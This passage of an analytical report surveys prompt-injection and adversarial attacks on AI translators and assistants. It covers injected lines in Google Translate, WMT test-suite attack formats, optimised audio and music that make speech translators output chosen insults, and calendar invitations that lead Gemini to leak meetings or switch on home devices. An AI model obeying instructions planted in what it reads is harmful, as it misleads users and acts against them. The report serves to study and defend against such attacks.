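But the need to understand an instruction doesn't by itself explain why a model obeys it. A human interpreter can understand and translate "sit down" without sitting. The problem arises when developers build a translator on a model that has also been trained to follow instructions. Researchers can avoid it by training a model only to translate. Sun and Miceli-Barone, whose experiments are described later in this section, used one such model, mBART-50, to prepare their test questions because it didn't tend to answer them.

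Newer translation tools may make the problem harder because their users also want to give instructions. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) studies translation for a particular audience and purpose. Its prompt contains a user's instruction about tone, style or context, followed by the text to translate, each labeled. The model has to follow the instruction but only translate the text, although both arrive in the same message. The study's evaluation prompt includes a separate field for output that is not a translation, which would cover cases where the model answers a question in the text instead of translating it.

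### Classic mode

Android Authority and Android Central reported that the fault occurred only in Advanced mode and recommended switching back to Classic. A small test in a personal blog post, *Google Translate pwned prompt injection attack reveals base model behaviours*, supports this. The blogger, who did not have Advanced mode, entered Japanese text with an injected instruction and got an ordinary translation of the Japanese.

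Classic mode resisted the instructions people tried, but the trials were informal and nobody has published a systematic comparison. It is worse at the idioms and slang that Google introduced Gemini to handle. A user reading a legal notice might reasonably accept clumsier sentences for a lower risk of injection, but an accidental mistranslation could mislead them as badly as an attack.

### Tricking one's own translator and misleading somebody else

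In the published tests, users knowingly typed the requests themselves. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls this direct injection, in which the user is the adversary, whereas the LessWrong post calls the fault an indirect prompt injection.

Direct injection does limited harm. A user may get a free chatbot or forbidden content. The forbidden content is a real problem for Google, but nobody unknowingly receives a false translation.

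An indirect injection would harm a reader who only wants to know what a text says. In an invented example, a landlord in Seoul advertises a flat in a Korean notice that says he keeps the deposit if the tenant leaves within a year. At the end he adds a line in English asking translation software to describe the deposit as refundable at any time. An English speaker pastes the notice into a translator, reads that the deposit is refundable, and signs the Korean contract.

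Translating the English back into Korean doesn't help the tenant, because it only repeats the false statement in a language the tenant can't read. Putting the original notice into a second, unrelated translator would be a better check. So would pasting in one clause at a time, which would separate the landlord's line from the clause it is meant to change.

The landlord also risks getting caught, since any Korean reader might notice the extra line. When the injection fails, the translator probably copies the English line into its output, as it did in several of the failed tests, and the tenant sees the attempt. At the 50% rate from the LessWrong post, about half of prospective tenants would read the false terms and the other half would see a suspicious request. On a web page, the landlord could hide the line, for example with white text on a white background, but a tenant who copied the whole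 page into the translator would still see it in the output if the injection failed.

In the published tests, Google Translate added an answer or an invented passage after a correct translation. It did not change the meaning of a particular clause and leave out the instruction, as this attack requires. That may well be possible with a model that follows requests in the text, but it requires more than answering a question in brackets. The LessWrong author also did not test document translation, website translation or the interface that other companies' software uses. A fault in website translation would be especially serious because one hostile page could mislead every visitor who reads it in translation.

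### Model size and language in the 2024 experiments

Two years before the Google case, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) studied whether larger models are less prone to this weakness in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*. They used mBART-50 to translate the 817 English questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, into German, French, Romanian and Russian. After removing bad translations, they made a hostile version of each question by adding an instruction at the start to answer the question instead of translating it.

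The tests covered six families of models, ranging from 61 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models generally translated ordinary questions better, but some of them did worse with the hostile sentence. In OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT families, translation quality from English into German and French peaked at the second or third of four model sizes, then dropped sharply. As with printed signs, the small models may not understand the hostile order well enough to follow it.

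Larger models were not always easier to hijack. Two later GPT-3.5 models of the same size as the largest GPT-3 reversed the decline. Meta's basic Llama 2 models got worse with size when their prompt contained no example of a translation, but a single example prevented this. The chat version of Llama 2 got worse and then better with increasing size. All these models are now several generations old.

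The language of the source text had a steadier effect. Averaged over all models, 90% of ordinary German questions were still questions in the English output, compared with 73% from English to German. With the hostile sentence in front, the figures were 63% and 49%. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that English distracts the models more because so much of their training data was in English.

The Google case only partly agrees with this. The injected request had to be in English, as their explanation would predict, but the trick failed when the source text was also in English. An English line in a Chinese text needs no translation into English, which may make the model more likely to treat it as a request. Nobody has tested this idea.

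### A failed translation with a higher score

Researchers usually score translations automatically with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases an output shares with a reference translation. Sun and Miceli-Barone give an example in which BLEU gave a higher score to an output that answered the text than to a correct translation.

| Text | Sentence | Published BLEU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
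| Reference | "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" | – |
| Answer instead of a translation | "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive." | 39 |
| Good translation | "What are some films still banned in Australia for offensiveness?" | 23 |

The standard formula shows how this can happen:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to p₄. B lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference. The answer repeats the reference's phrase "banned in Australia for being offensive", so three of its seven four-word sequences match. The good translation replaces "movies" and "being offensive" with equally good words, but each replacement breaks up several sequences, so only two of its eight four-word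 sequences match.

However, the published gap looks too large. If punctuation marks count as words, as they do in standard software, the BLEU formula gives about 44 for the good translation and 45 for the answer. Different settings might explain the published scores. The answer still scores slightly higher, so BLEU can't be relied on to detect an injection.

Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore also counted how many outputs ended with a question mark, since every correct translation of a question should. This catches most outputs that answer the question, but it can miss other failures. Some Llama 2 models repeated the English question without translating it, so they had a high question-mark score but a BLEU score below 10. Using both measures works better than using either alone.

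### Five attack formats at WMT 2024

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual comparison in which research groups and companies translate the same texts. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) added hostile questions to every language pair in the 2024 comparison. Most pairs had English as the source, but others included Czech into Ukrainian and Japanese into Chinese.

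One of their five attack formats was the direct order from the earlier study. The other four were meant to make the model treat the translation as finished. The first of these contained a short text and its translation, followed by an instruction to answer a question. The second added an example question and answer to prime the model for the new task. The last two put the same material into JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, in case the translator processed the attacker's labels as its own.

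The systems included general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, language models further trained for translation, and four commercial online translators that the organisers anonymised. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows the share of outputs it labelled as answers.

| Attack | General-purpose models | Models specialised in translation | Online translators |
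| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Direct order | 46% | 26% | 14% |
| Change of task | 39% | 31% | 32% |
| Change of task with an example | 36% | 27% | 28% |
| Change of task in JSON | 13% | 10% | 6% |
| Change of task in JSON with an example | 22% | 10% | 6% |

The 6% to 7% without an attack may be mistakes by the judge or answers the models gave unprompted, and the other figures probably contain some of the same error. The low JSON figures also look better than they are, because with the last format general-purpose models translated only 47% of the inputs and answered 22%. Nearly a third of their outputs were neither, though a reader would notice most of those.

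Miceli-Barone and Sun conclude that the online translators were the most robust, with the specialised models close behind. The table supports this for direct orders, but the online translators had no advantage over the specialised models against a change of task. Miceli-Barone and Sun also found that systems that translated ordinary text better tended to resist attacks better, but translation quality explained only about 14% of the variation between systems.

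In the Czech and Japanese tests, online translators' performance dropped most when the attack was in English instead of the expected source language. With the two JSON formats, the share of their outputs in the correct target language fell by more than 60 percentage points. A translator set to translate from Czech may leave English text unchanged, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the translators followed the attacker's instructions.

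As published, the test suite could not have revealed the Google fault, because the WMT format allowed only single-line inputs and the trick in Google Translate worked only when the request stood on its own line. The organisers also anonymised the four online translators, so readers cannot tell from the results whether Google Translate was one of them. Even if it was, Google moved it to Gemini a year later. The 2024 results are therefore no evidence that commercial translators are robust today.

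### Refusing a text only when the model would obey it

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the WMT tests on current translators, but newer work on defences includes translation. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that most detectors reject any text containing an injected instruction, even when the model would have ignored it and completed the task. A translator with such a detector could refuse a whole rental notice because of one harmless line.

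BASIS makes two predictions before the model writes anything. One is whether the text contains an injected instruction, and the other is whether the model will follow it. Both use the model's attention, as the detector for altered recordings does. For each attention head, a component that distributes attention separately from the others, BASIS calculates

ρ = I / (I + D + ε)

I is the attention on the developer's instructions, D is the attention on the text to process, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value near 1 means the head attends mainly to the instructions, and a value near 0 means it attends mainly to the text. Two simple classifiers learn from these values, and BASIS rejects the input only if both predictions are positive.

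On translation with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, BASIS and an older attention-based method both detected the presence of injections perfectly. PromptGuard, a detector that reads only the text, scored 0.73 out of 1 on F1, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. But detecting whether an injection is present is the easier prediction, and a translator would also need testing on recipes, manuals and other harmless texts full of instructions.

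The figures for the second prediction come from sentiment classification, not translation. BASIS rejected between 0% and 12.4% of the injected texts that the model would have resisted, depending on how carefully the developer had worded the instructions. Detectors that reject every injection they find blocked nearly all of these texts. At most 3.8% of all attacks both succeeded against the model and got past BASIS. If translation gives similar results, BASIS would suit a translator much better than refusing every suspicious text. Google has the access to Gemini's internals that BASIS needs.

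Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes other protections for Gemini, including classifiers that look for injections, the removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. It is unclear which of these Google Translate uses. Asking for confirmation wouldn't help with the rental notice, because the translator takes no action for the tenant to approve.

### Camera translation and captions on glasses

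The published tests of Google Translate all used typed or pasted text. Nobody seems to have shown the same fault when a phone or glasses translate a sign through the camera, or when glasses display translated captions. Foreign-language signs have misled assistants, but those assistants were answering questions rather than translating the signs.

The fault could also affect camera translation if the camera software recognised the words and passed them to the same language model. Text on a sign usually runs over several lines, as the attack requires, and an English line under a Korean one looks normal in a place with many tourists. But software that translates each line separately, so that it can draw the result over the original, might separate the request from the text it refers to. An attack through a phone's camera also looks less likely because, according to the early reports, readers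 who tried typed text on phones in February 2026 got ordinary translations.

A wearer would be less likely to notice a successful attack than someone at a desktop computer. The computer shows the original beside the translation, so a stray English line remains visible. Software that covers a sign with its translation hides the original, and glasses that speak the translation don't display the text.

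The app captions conversations from speech, which has no line breaks, so the February trick would need a different form. That part of the app has also used Gemini since December 2025, when Yao announced a test version of live spoken translation through headphones. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* introduces a newer model for it on Android and iOS. Attackers can also target spoken translation by altering the sound itself, without including an instruction to the model.

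## Altered audio that makes speech translators say something else

An attacker can alter a recording so that a speech translator outputs a sentence nobody spoke, in fluent French or Mandarin. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, did this with Meta's Seamless models and NVIDIA's Canary, all of which translate speech directly. (This is a different team from the one that disguised voice commands as ultrasound and whispers.)

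The attacks are targeted. The attacker chooses in advance the sentence the translator should produce, and the attack fails if the translator makes some other mistake. The chosen sentences were short insults and reproaches, such as "You make me sick." and "Are you insane?". The attacker needs the model's weights, so the results apply directly only to open models.

### Noise added to a recording

The first method adds noise to an existing recording, such as the soundtrack of a video that a platform will subtitle automatically. Inside the translator, an encoder turns the sound into numbers, and a decoder uses these to write the translation one token at a time. To change the output language, the developer gives the decoder a different language marker. The attacker looks for the noise δ that solves

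minimise Σₗ Σₘ CE( D( S(x + δ), zₗ,₍<ₘ₎ ), yₗ,ₘ )

x is the original recording, S the encoder and D the decoder. yₗ,ₘ is token number m of the attacker's sentence in language l, and zₗ,₍<ₘ₎ stands for the tokens before it. CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the decoder gives the wanted token a low probability. The program adjusts δ and repeats until the translator outputs the sentence in every chosen language or the attempts run out. A limit ε keeps the noise down, and a filter confines it to frequencies between 1 and 4 kHz.

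Liu and colleagues paired each of 12 recordings, two in each of six languages, with each of five target sentences, giving 60 trials per setting. The table shows how often the English output carried the attacker's meaning.

| Model | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seamless Large | 53% | 87% | 98% |
| Seamless Medium | 73% | 95% | 100% |
| Seamless M4T v2 | 42% | 90% | 95% |
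| Seamless Expressive | 60% | 82% | 92% |

The language of the original recording had little effect on the attack's success rate. The output language mattered more. At ε = 0.1, the success rate for Seamless Large ranged from 68% for German to 95% for French.

The sound quality scores suggest that listeners could hear the changes, although Liu and colleagues call them imperceptible in their abstract. At the default setting, ε = 0.1, altered recordings scored about 1.4 on PESQ, a measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5. Even at ε = 0.01 they scored only about 2.4, and at that level the attack on Seamless Large worked about half the time. Twenty people also rated the recordings, and Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the noise at the default level didn't significantly affect how well listeners followed the speech, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody would notice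 it. Listeners might still put up with the noise on a video with poor sound.

This method also doesn't work on spontaneous conversation, because the attacker has to compute the noise for a particular recording. It suits videos, podcasts and recorded announcements.

### Why several languages work better than one

An attacker who wants to mislead viewers of an international video doesn't know which translation each will choose. Liu and colleagues therefore compared noise computed for English output alone with noise computed for four languages together, using Seamless Large at ε = 0.1.

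| Output language | Noise computed for English | Noise computed for English, Mandarin, German and French |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 87% | 97% |
| Mandarin | 32% | 95% |
| German | 45% | 93% |
| French | 50% | 95% |
| Italian | 23% | 88% |
| Spanish | 37% | 92% |

The improvement in Italian and Spanish is notable because neither language was used to compute the noise. Liu and colleagues attribute it to Seamless's encoder, whose output largely represents the meaning of speech, whatever the language. Noise computed for one output language can succeed by exploiting a quirk in how the decoder writes that language, but noise that has to work in four languages is more likely to change the encoded meaning, which also changes translations into other languages.

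The extra languages also made the attack on Canary more successful in smaller tests. The noise produced the English sentence in 4 of 10 trials when it was computed for English alone, and in all 10 when it was computed for all four languages that Canary supports.

The attacker can also choose a wording that the model already tends to produce. Liu and colleagues had Seamless translate each target sentence repeatedly between languages and kept the version that appeared most often. "Are you insane?" became "Are you crazy?", and "Shame on you." became "You should be ashamed." It was easier to make the model produce these versions, especially in languages that were not used to compute the altered audio.

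None of this shows that altered audio would work on a model the attacker has no access to. Liu and colleagues report results for several models under the heading of generalizability, but they seem to have computed new noise for each one. The attack worked better on Seamless Medium than on Seamless Large, their default model, which would be odd if they had reused noise computed for Large.

### What counted as the attacker's sentence

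Comparing words would undercount successful attacks, because an attacker who wanted the translator to say "Shame on you" has also succeeded if it says "You should be ashamed". Liu and colleagues instead used two automatic scores. One compares the overall meaning of two sentences, and the other estimates whether one sentence follows from the other. To set the pass mark, they had ChatGPT write six rewordings of each target and took the lowest score among the six.

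This makes the test fairly lenient. When the noise was computed only for English, 27 of the 60 German outputs passed, although the 60 outputs averaged 0.12 on the second score. Since that score can't be negative, the 27 that passed averaged at most 0.27. Two pairs of sentences that Liu and colleagues present as having the same meaning scored 0.42 and 0.66. Some of the German outputs that passed may therefore have been only loosely related to the target. The problem is smaller for languages included in the computation, where the average scores were much higher.

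### Music that translates into a sentence

Liu and colleagues noticed that the models translated music with no speech or singing into sentences. Their second attack exploits this fault to make the models produce words the attacker chooses.

The attack uses a music generator that starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by a text description, chords and a beat. It keeps the description fixed and adjusts the starting noise and the parts of the generator that process chords and beat until the music makes the translator output the chosen sentence. Because translation models have low confidence when translating music, the attack also favors changes that make each word of that sentence more probable.

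The computed music can be as loud as any other music because it doesn't have to resemble an original recording. An attacker can also reuse one piece in many videos. In tests with ten sentences, music computed for four languages succeeded 9 or 10 times out of 10 in each of the six languages on Seamless Large, and every time in all four of Canary's languages. The attack could use techno, classical or orchestral music.

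Liu and colleagues then played music through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone and an iPhone 12. They had prepared the music by simulating echo, background noise and people talking. The attack succeeded in 56% of 1,200 trials with Seamless Large and Canary. The success rate ranged from 42% when Seamless translated into Spanish with the phone to 78% when Canary translated into French with the microphone. Each group of 60 trials reused only six pieces of music, so the rates are better evidence of how well those pieces work than of how easily an attacker could make another.

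Although the preparation mixed speech into the music, the published account of the room test doesn't describe anyone speaking during playback. The results therefore show that music can put a sentence into a translator's output when there is little else to translate, but not that it can replace what a person is saying at that moment, which would be a more serious attack on a conversation.

Listeners gave the music good ratings on a scale that measured only how unpleasant it sounded. People at a conference would notice the music, and the attack relies on them not connecting it with the translation.

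### Removing the attack without recovering the speech

Simple audio processing weakened both attacks. Reducing the altered recordings to 8 bits per sample cut the success rate on Seamless Large from 87% to 20%. Resampling them to 12 kHz cut it to 35%, and MP3 compression cut it to 45%. For the attack that used music, 8-bit reduction and resampling each cut successes from nine out of ten to four out of ten.

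However, the translations still didn't match what the speaker had said. Their score for similarity in overall meaning to the original rose from 0.03 to at most 0.14. In the study's examples, unrelated sentences scored 0.05 and 0.09, and sentences with the same meaning scored 0.56 and 0.71. In many cases the processing must have replaced the attacker's sentence with another wrong one. This helps if the attacker's sentence was dangerous, but the listener still doesn't learn what the speaker said.

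### Where an error enters, and what text it leaves behind

A cascaded translator transcribes speech and then translates the transcript, so a false sentence caused by altered audio appears in the transcript, just as a hidden command does. The speaker could spot it there because the transcript is in their own language. If the transcript is right but the translation is wrong, the fault lies in the translation module.

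An end-to-end model may leave no such evidence. Seamless generates text before it produces speech, but that text is in the listener's language. The listener can read it but has nothing to compare it with, and the speaker, who knows what was said, usually can't read it.

Some products also provide a transcript of the original speech, but the model didn't necessarily translate from that text. Google's documentation for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, warns that language detection can fail with strong accents or similar languages, but says this should affect only the transcript. This implies that the translation doesn't depend on the transcript, so a correct transcript wouldn't prove that the translation was correct.

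Cascades also translate well. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 cascades, 4 direct translation models and 6 language models that accept speech on 16 benchmarks. The cascades were the most reliable overall, although the newest speech language models matched or beat them in some settings. But cascades are slower because two models run in turn, recognition errors carry over into the translation, and the transcript loses the speaker's tone. Papi and colleagues didn't test attacks and Liu and colleagues didn't test a cascade, so neither study measured how much the extra transcript protects users.

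Many translators now imitate the speaker's tone and voice, which makes a false translation more convincing than it would be in a standard synthetic voice. The listener may also blame the speaker for it. Google says that Gemini 3.5 Live Translate preserves the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. The attack worked in 82% of trials at the default noise level on Seamless Expressive, the version designed to carry over vocal style. However, Liu and colleagues judged only the translated text, not whether the insult sounded like the speaker. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) notes that large commercial cascades have also improved at transferring a speaker's timbre.

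Google adds an inaudible watermark, SynthID, to all the speech its models generate. The watermark can later show that a voice was artificial, but it can't distinguish a false translation from a true one, because both carry it.

### Translators in earbuds, phones and glasses

Apple, Google and Meta all sell or give away live translation, and their designs differ in ways that matter for these attacks.

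Live Translation on **Apple's AirPods** works with an iPhone 15 Pro or later. The user first downloads both languages, and all processing then takes place on the phone, according to Apple's *Use Live Translation with your AirPods*. The feature belongs to Apple Intelligence, which uses generative models, and Apple's *Use Live Translation on iPhone* advises users to check important information. Both facts suggest that the system includes a language model, but they don't show whether the system is a cascade. The user hears the translation in Siri's voice, not an imitation of the speaker's, and can also read it in Apple's Translate app, according to Which?'s *We tested Apple's Live Translation feature*. If the other person has no AirPods, the user can show them a live transcription in their language on the iPhone, according to Apple (2025).

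**Google Translate** has used Gemini 3.5 Live Translate on Android and iOS since June 2026, and it works with any headphones. The model listens continuously and produces translated speech a few seconds behind the speaker, in more than 70 languages. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) states that it is based on Gemini 3 Pro, so it is certainly a language model. Developers' programs send sound to Google's servers in pieces a tenth of a second long, and the app presumably does something similar. The developer version accepts no instructions and can't use tools, so a successful attack could make it say something false but couldn't make it send a message.

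**Meta's glasses** use a cascade, at least in the version that Jaloza describes for the company in *Speaking Our Languages*. The wearer hears the translation about 2.7 seconds behind the other person's speech. Jaloza says all three steps run on the glasses. That can no longer be true for every language, because Meta's *How to use live translation on AI glasses* lists 20 languages that work with a connection and only six that also work without one. Neither source says whether a large language model does the translation. The Meta AI app shows a transcript in both languages, and the Display model shows captions in the lens.

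Liu and colleagues tested none of these products. Meta made Seamless, but that doesn't show that the glasses use it, and Jaloza's cascade has a different design. Google's translator is the most similar to the tested models because it translates speech to speech, but its weights are secret. The products also process sound in ways that the study didn't simulate. Ray-Ban Meta glasses combine five microphones to separate the wearer's voice from the other person's, which could weaken music coming from the side. Google designed its model to filter out noise and music but warns that some background sound may get through.

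### Sentences that nobody planned

Translators also invent sentences without an attacker. The clearest measurements are for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which developers use in cascades and whose encoder they build into speech language models. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech, for which the correct output is nothing. The model wrote words for 62% of 42 clips of near-silence, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds.

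The cause is similar to the weakness that adversarial music exploits. Whisper's decoder is a language model that continues text based on sound. When the sound contains little usable information, the decoder relies on what it learned from its training text and writes a likely sentence.

In an earlier study, from 2025, the same model produced some output for 40.3% of inputs without speech, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), while in Zolkepli's test it produced at least a full stop for every clip. Different sounds and settings may explain the gap. Zolkepli also turned off the usual safeguards, such as retrying when the model's confidence is low, so a finished product should produce such output less often.

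Invented text is much rarer in recordings of people talking. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study of more than 13,000 clips that found a whole invented phrase or sentence in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts. In 38% of those cases the invented text was harmful, for example because it added violence. It appeared more often in transcripts of speakers with long pauses.

Newer models also invent more text when the audio is noisy. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, tested two speech language models, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral. Invented sentences made up 1.1% of each model's transcripts of English speeches from the European Parliament, but 20.6% of Qwen2-Audio's transcripts of English telephone calls and 15.8% of Voxtral's. The true rates may be higher, because the automatic labelling found fewer than half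 of the inventions that people identified in a sample of parliamentary speeches.

No comparable figures seem to exist for the translators on sale. *MECAT* (2025) includes two silent clips in which several open models reported speech. One Qwen model reported a man saying he was going to be a daddy. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either clip, and Gemini 3 Pro, the basis of Google's translator, reported none in the first. Two clips are too few to test the models reliably, and the models were describing sounds, not translating speech.

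Ordinary errors can also remove words. A developer reported one such error on Google's forum, in *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview consistently truncates the last words of translated audio output*. Nobody has confirmed the report, but a listener who misses the end of a sentence may miss a condition attached to an offer.

Developers can train a model to stay silent more often, but it may then drop real speech. One Malay version of Whisper wrote words for only 9% of non-speech clips, but it produced nothing for 58% of the clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase. Zolkepli got a better balance by training on silence and on synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that the model learned to recognise when the audio really contained them. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of near-silent clips and recognised more of the spoken phrases than the original.

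### What a listener with one language could notice

Listeners can rarely tell from a single false sentence whether someone attacked the translator. An insult looks more deliberate than "thank you for watching", a phrase Whisper tends to hallucinate, but hallucinations can be offensive too. The insults in Liu's study are easier to notice than most false translations would be. A listener who hears "You make me sick" from a smiling tour guide will probably suspect the software. A changed price or departure time would be harder to notice because it would fit the situation, but the study didn't test whether an attacker can alter one detail and leave the rest of a sentence intact.

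Timing is a weak clue that a translation is false. These translators normally run a few seconds late, so a sentence produced by music during a pause would seem to belong to the last speaker. The voice is also an unreliable clue. Google warns that its translator can switch to a different voice after a long pause, assign the wrong gender, or stay on one voice when several people speak in quick succession.

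A transcript in both languages helps most if the two people look at it together, since each can check the half in their own language. Google introduced its live mode with such a transcript, but a user holding the phone to their ear can't read it. Since September 2026, Android users have also been able to keep translating with the screen locked (Kapur, 2026, *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android*). More than a third of live sessions last over five minutes, according to Kapur, and few people are likely to watch a transcript for that long. Apple's app doesn't let users save a conversation, so they can't ask a bilingual friend to check it afterwards.

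Software could warn the listener instead. Waldendorf and colleagues trained a detector on the translation model's attention. When the model invents a sentence, its attention often returns to the start of the recording instead of moving along with the words. The detector worked better than older methods on parliamentary speech, but on telephone calls one version flagged 76% of Qwen2-Audio's sentences when about 21% were inventions. A listener would soon ignore such a warning. Nobody has tested the detector on Liu's attacks, which might produce a different attention pattern because the attacker computes the audio to match each word of the false sentence.

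An easier check is to ask the speaker to rephrase the important part, away from any music. Noise computed for a recording doesn't affect a new sentence spoken live, and if the translator invented something at random, it is unlikely to produce the same meaning again. The speaker can also write down a price, dose or time.

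## Calendar invitations that give orders to Gemini

A translation tool can only mislead the people who rely on it, but an assistant that also has access to a calendar, a phone or a heating system can do harm even if no one believes what it says. Researchers have shown this twice with Google's Gemini assistant, mostly by sending the user meeting invitations.

### Private meetings copied into a new event

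The security company Miggo reported the more recent attack in January 2026. The Hacker News (2026) describes these steps:

1. The attacker sends the target a normal-looking invitation, with an instruction to Gemini in the event's description.
2. The text lies dormant until the user asks Gemini about their schedule, for instance whether they have any meetings on Tuesday.
3. To answer, Gemini reads the user's events, including the attacker's description.
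4. Gemini follows the instruction. It summarises the user's meetings for a particular day, private ones included, and writes the summary into a new calendar event.
5. It gives the user a harmless answer.

With many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could open the new event and read the summary. Google has since fixed the flaw. Neither The Hacker News nor SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* gives a success rate or mentions real victims.

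Miggo told SecurityWeek that the instruction could plausibly have come from the user. People ask assistants to summarise their meetings and create events. The request was harmful only because a stranger had written it, so it contained little that a filter for suspicious wording could catch.

A month earlier, Google had fixed a related flaw, GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, its version of Gemini for companies. The flaw exposed data from corporate Gmail, Calendar and Docs accounts, but nobody had reported actual harm, according to the OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025).

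### Fourteen scenarios from 2025

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) made Gemini open windows and start video calls. They attacked their own accounts through Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. Most attacks put the instruction in the title of a calendar event, and a few put it in the subject line of an email.

Gemini's main model, the orchestrator, planned each task and called on separate agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and the phone's own functions. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent shared only its output. This was meant to stop hostile text in the calendar from reaching the agent that controls the house.

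But when a user asks for their appointments, the calendar agent returns the list of events, so the attacker's event title reached the orchestrator as part of the answer. The title contained an instruction for Gemini to wait until the user said something like "thank you" and then call another agent. Many people thank an assistant after it reads out their appointments, and when the user did so, Gemini switched on the boiler.

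| Scenario | What the attack used | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live video of the user | Zoom on the phone | Critical | Medium |
| Opening the windows | Google Home | Critical | Medium |
| Theft of email data | The phone's browser | Critical | Medium |
| A worm that emails itself to contacts (not run) | Browser and email | Critical | Medium |
| Theft of meeting titles | The phone's browser | Very high | Medium |
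| Phishing (not run) | A link in Gemini's answer | Very high | Medium |
| Abuse read aloud | Google Assistant's voice | High | Low |
| Turning on the boiler | Google Home | High | Low |
| Turning on the lights | Google Home | High | Low |
| Finding the user's approximate location | The phone's browser | High | Low |
| Advertising | Gemini's answer | Medium | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Google Calendar | Medium | Very low |
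| Downloading a file to the phone | The phone's browser | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation (not run) | Gemini's saved memory | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues describe all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but they infer three of them from other results: phishing from the advertising attack, the worm from the email theft, and disinformation from another researcher's work. The attacks that opened apps worked only on Android.

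The attack stole the titles of six meetings by making Gemini write them into a web address, which the phone's browser then opened. The attacker's server recorded the address. Opening a page also reveals the phone's IP address, from which the attacker can estimate the phone's neighbourhood or town.

The attacker needs to know the target's email address and get the invitation into the target's calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The stricter settings would stop many strangers but not a spouse, boss or colleague, whom Nassi et al. name among the likely attackers.

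### How far to trust the ratings

Nassi and colleagues adapted their ratings from a standard for car security. Each rating combines how bad the outcome would be with how likely the attack is. For the likelihood, they average six scores from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks need a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no particular moment (3), the target's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine question from the user (2):

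(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The study reports that 73% of the threats carry a high to critical risk, but only 10 of the 14 threats it lists, or 71%, are in that range. The 73% may come from counting the Zoom attack twice, once for the invitation and once for the email, which would make 11 of 15.

The lower ratings in the last column are weaker evidence, because Nassi and colleagues estimated the effect of the defences without testing them. They assume that, with the defences in place, an attacker would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The resulting likelihood scores average about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack counts as "moderately likely". If the preparation took weeks instead of months, the average would rise to 1.33 and all six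 medium risks would become high.

Google received the findings on 22 February 2025. In its published reply, it called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had sent it videos of attacks on its products. It also said it had sped up work on its confirmations, link checks and injection classifiers. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held, but it gave no figures.

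Miggo disclosed its attack about seven months after that reply. The attack used an instruction in ordinary language and didn't need a cluster of processors. Neither press report says when Miggo ran its tests or which of Google's defences were active then, so the attack doesn't prove that those defences failed. But it suggests that attackers may not need months of expert preparation.

### From a hostile input to an effect

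Both attacks follow the same chain:

hostile input → model → tool call → effect

The effect is a change outside the conversation, such as a new event or an open window. For the whole chain, the probability of success is

P(read) × P(followed, if read) × P(call goes through, if followed) × P(harm, if the call goes through)

A calendar is a good place to start an attack because the text stays there, whereas a printed sign works only while it is in view. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks such attacks into the stages used to describe malware, notes that the invitation can take effect whenever the user asks about their events, but isn't guaranteed to.

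The evidence for each link varies with the kind of input. This table also includes the attacks from earlier sections that used pictures, sound and software libraries.

| Input | Does the model follow it? | Does it lead to an action? | Evidence on glasses or headsets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text in an invitation or email | Yes | Yes, in Gemini on phones and the web | None found |
| Text in a picture | Yes | Wrong commands for a robotic vehicle, and wrong landings by a simulated drone | Ray-Ban Meta glasses gave a different answer but took no action |
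| Sound | Yes | Yes, a phone sent the user's live location to someone | By accident, a command over loudspeakers started Live AI on many pairs of glasses |
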